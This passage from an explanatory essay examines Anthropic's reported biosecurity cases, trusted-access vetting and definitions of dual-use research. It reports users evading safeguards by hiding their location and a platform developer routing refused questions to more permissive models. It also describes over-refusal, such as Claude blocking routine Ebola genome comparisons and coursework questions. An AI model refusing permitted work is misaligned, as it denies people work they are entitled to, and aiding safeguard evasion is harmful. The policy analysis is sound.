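In the venom and toxin cases, Anthropic closed the accounts because the users were in places where it does not offer its service, so it did not have to decide whether the biology was acceptable. A researcher doing the same work in a supported country would have been a harder case, because the classifiers had largely allowed the work and no regional rule would have applied.

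The grant application on the smallpox group of viruses shows how easily a description can change the impression of a project. Anthropic reports that the researchers proposed to confirm that a genetic change would weaken the virus. Gounder's summary instead describes an attempt to help such viruses evade immune defences. The application did concern how these viruses evade the immune system, but the two descriptions give opposite accounts of its aim. A classifier or a hurried reviewer could misread the aim in the same way.

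In the chikungunya case, the platform that had carried the request soon resumed operating, and its developer set it to send sensitive questions to other companies' models. Gounder notes that Anthropic did not disclose which model received them or whether it answered. The research continued, and Claude later helped edit some of the results, which the researchers described as reducing the virus's abilities.

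### How other scientists read the cases

Andrew Weber, a former US assistant secretary of defense who reviewed the report before publication, told Volz that the cases were "chilling examples" of state-sponsored weapons developers using AI, a stronger claim than Anthropic made. Koblentz thought no one could tell from the report whether the research had any connection to a weapons programme. He did not find it suspicious that someone was studying these viruses, because they already circulate in parts of the world and threaten public health.

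Kristian Andersen, a virologist at Scripps Research, was more critical. He thought many and perhaps all of the experiments were basic biology, according to Dnews' *Μπορεί η AI να βοηθήσει στη δημιουργία βιολογικών όπλων;*, a Greek account of reporting in the journal *Science*. Researchers often take mutations that have already appeared in nature and study their effects in a safer form of the virus, which can show how a disease spreads or how to treat it.

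Wain-Hobson objects that conscientious researchers doing basic science don't usually hide who they are, as the people in all five cases tried to do. This is a reasonable ground for suspicion, but Anthropic blocks some countries entirely, so a legitimate scientist in one of them would have to hide their location to use Claude. An unnamed biosecurity expert told Gounder that the cases were compatible with this explanation. The vague progress reports are harder to explain this way, since the researcher already had access and was obscuring the work itself.

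Others questioned how much AI had contributed. Marc Eloit, a virologist retired from the Institut Pasteur whom Wain-Hobson quotes, said he had seen no case that would have been impossible without AI, though he thought AI made such methods accessible to more people. Gigi Gronvall, who has advised Anthropic, wants companies to keep publishing real incidents but warns that people may be overestimating how much current models can help someone misuse biology.

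Wain-Hobson also quotes Kevin Esvelt, a biologist at MIT, as saying he finds no evidence of an imminent attack but is very worried about rapidly improving AI combined with weakened public health institutions. The quotation may be misattributed, because part of it closely matches a heading in Gounder's article.

### When a company decides which research proceeds

Some scientists worry more about a private company stopping Claude from helping with the five projects than about the projects themselves. Wain-Hobson quotes one academic's fear that companies like Anthropic can judge research dangerous and "just shut it down". David Gillum of Arizona State University asks how much power private technology companies should have over which research AI may support.

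So far, that power has been limited. Anthropic could withdraw its own model but could not stop the chikungunya research. The objection will become more serious if laboratories depend on a few AI models, because a refusal could then delay a project as much as losing a grant. A scientist can usually ask a funder for reasons and apply elsewhere, but an automated filter may give no explanation, and other companies' filters may block the same question.

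Wain-Hobson doubts that scientists would do better if the decision were left to them. He argues that academics have defended dangerous virus experiments before, and that they disagree so widely that any consensus would come too late. He is not neutral, since he has campaigned against this kind of research, but the reactions to the five cases show how much experts can disagree.

Governments could take over some of these decisions. Koblentz and Filippa Lentzos of King's College London both want some government regulation of who may use powerful AI models for biological research, according to Dnews. No US law required Anthropic to build the classifier that blocked the chikungunya request, or to tell anyone about it. Tom Inglesby of the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security praised the company for doing both, but considered it a serious problem that they were voluntary. He told Bettelheim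 and Owens that the public needs to know someone is reviewing the most powerful models for national security risks.

### Trusted access and how vetting works

Under trusted access, developers rely partly on who is making a request, rather than only on the request itself. Anthropic concluded from the venom and toxin cases that a classifier can't reliably identify a specialist's intent, and that the company can therefore safely offer its models' most advanced biological abilities only through programmes for trusted users. Classifiers would still guard the most dangerous material.

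Anthropic's exemptions for some life science customers are an early form of this. The company wants future vetting to use information about accounts and institutions, and it wants to keep enough data to notice misuse later. Without records, nobody could tell whether a trusted customer had stayed within the approved work.

OpenAI announced a special access programme for life science research when it released GPT-5 in August 2025. The programme would give vetted customers a less restricted version of the model for work such as biodefence. OpenAI's Daybreak programme applies the same principle to cyber security.

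Google DeepMind controls access to AlphaFold 3, one of its biological tools. Since November 2024, academics have been able to apply for the model's weights for non-commercial research, and Google decides who receives them. This vetting also has a commercial purpose.

Vetting works best on people who falsely claim to be scientists, and less well on real scientists at real institutes, as the users in Anthropic's cases apparently were. The Biopreparat researchers would have had real qualifications, and many would have sincerely believed their work was peaceful. A reviewer would have needed to know what the institute was for, and governments are more likely than AI companies to have that intelligence.

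Strict vetting can also exclude legitimate researchers. A good scientist at a small start-up or a poorly funded hospital may not have an employer, publication record or safety committee to vouch for them, as a researcher at a famous university does. Weber would deny access to researchers in Russia, China and North Korea because he believes those states are developing biological weapons. That would be simpler to enforce than case-by-case judgement, but it would also exclude scientists there who study outbreaks that could spread worldwide.

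The Frontier Model Forum suggests starting with safe and defensive uses before opening biological tools to more people. This would give developers time to learn from a small group. They would still have to judge intent, since defensive work can require much of the same knowledge as an attack.

### What wrongful refusals cost

Andersen reported that Claude could block a request to compare the genomes of two strains of Ebola, which is routine work for a virologist. During an outbreak, such a comparison might help show where the virus came from, so even a short delay could matter.

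Anthropic has accepted more refusals of this kind as its models have improved. ABC News' *Anthropic says it blocked misuse of AI* (2026) reports that the company now restricts a wide range of dual-use questions on recent models such as Claude Fable 5. In Cremieux's *Anthropic, please don’t ruin bio for everyone*, an anonymous biologist complains that the safeguards on Fable 5 at release blocked questions about personal health and undergraduate coursework. The article is an angry opinion piece, but many harmless people ask such questions.

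The harm from wrongly flagging people is easy to overlook because it is spread across so many of them. In the invented example with 10 million users, if each of the 99,999 people wrongly flagged lost two hours, together they would lose about 200,000 hours, or roughly 100 years of full-time work. Preventing a single pandemic would justify a far greater loss, but most of the 99 malicious users would probably have failed anyway, and some could have found the same help elsewhere.

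Refusals can also weaken safety. In the chikungunya case, the platform's developer turned to more permissive models because of Claude's refusals, and legitimate scientists have the same reason to switch. When they do, the more careful company can no longer see their work, and its less careful competitors gain business.

A developer can reduce the harm of refusing innocent users without answering every question. It can explain a refusal, answer the safe part of a question, or offer a quick way to apply for access. These measures are slower and more expensive than an automatic block, but they give innocent users an alternative to leaving.

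### How governments define research of concern

Governments faced this problem long before AI, and their definitions mostly don't depend on a scientist's intent. The US policy of 2012 defined dual-use research of concern as life science research that someone could directly misapply to pose a significant threat to public health, agriculture, the environment or national security. It required oversight of federally funded projects that involved one of 15 listed agents or toxins and could reasonably be expected to produce one of seven listed effects.

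A list is easy to apply, but it can leave out dangerous research. The 2012 list included highly dangerous bird flu, so it would have covered a federally funded American project like the one in Anthropic's bird flu case. A similar project on chikungunya, which was not listed, would have fallen outside the policy however dangerous the planned changes were. A 2024 revision covered more agents and added a separate category for research that could create or enhance a pathogen with pandemic potential.

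The May 2025 executive order that called for new DNA screening rules also defined "dangerous gain-of-function research". An experiment qualifies if it seeks or achieves certain outcomes, such as making an infectious agent more harmful, and could have significant consequences for society. According to Wain-Hobson, such research on chikungunya can't now receive federal money. Because the definition has no fixed list of pathogens, it adapts better to new threats, but scientists can disagree beforehand about what an experiment will achieve.

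The World Health Organization describes dual-use research of concern as research that is intended to provide a clear benefit but could easily be misapplied to do harm. This definition suits a university committee reviewing honest colleagues, but it does not cover a secret weapons programme, whose research has no beneficial intent.

The European Union's export rules focus instead on whether goods, software or technology can serve both civil and military purposes. They control listed items but exempt basic scientific research. If Andersen is right that the experiments in Anthropic's report were basic biology, that exemption might cover much of the knowledge, although physical samples would have to be assessed separately.

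A university committee applying one of these definitions can read the whole research plan, visit the laboratory and ask for changes, whereas an AI company usually has only the messages and files that a user provides. However, the committee may not be told about work done entirely on a computer. The 2024 US policy encouraged but did not require institutions to oversee computer models that could help design dangerous pathogens, even though agents are best at computational work.
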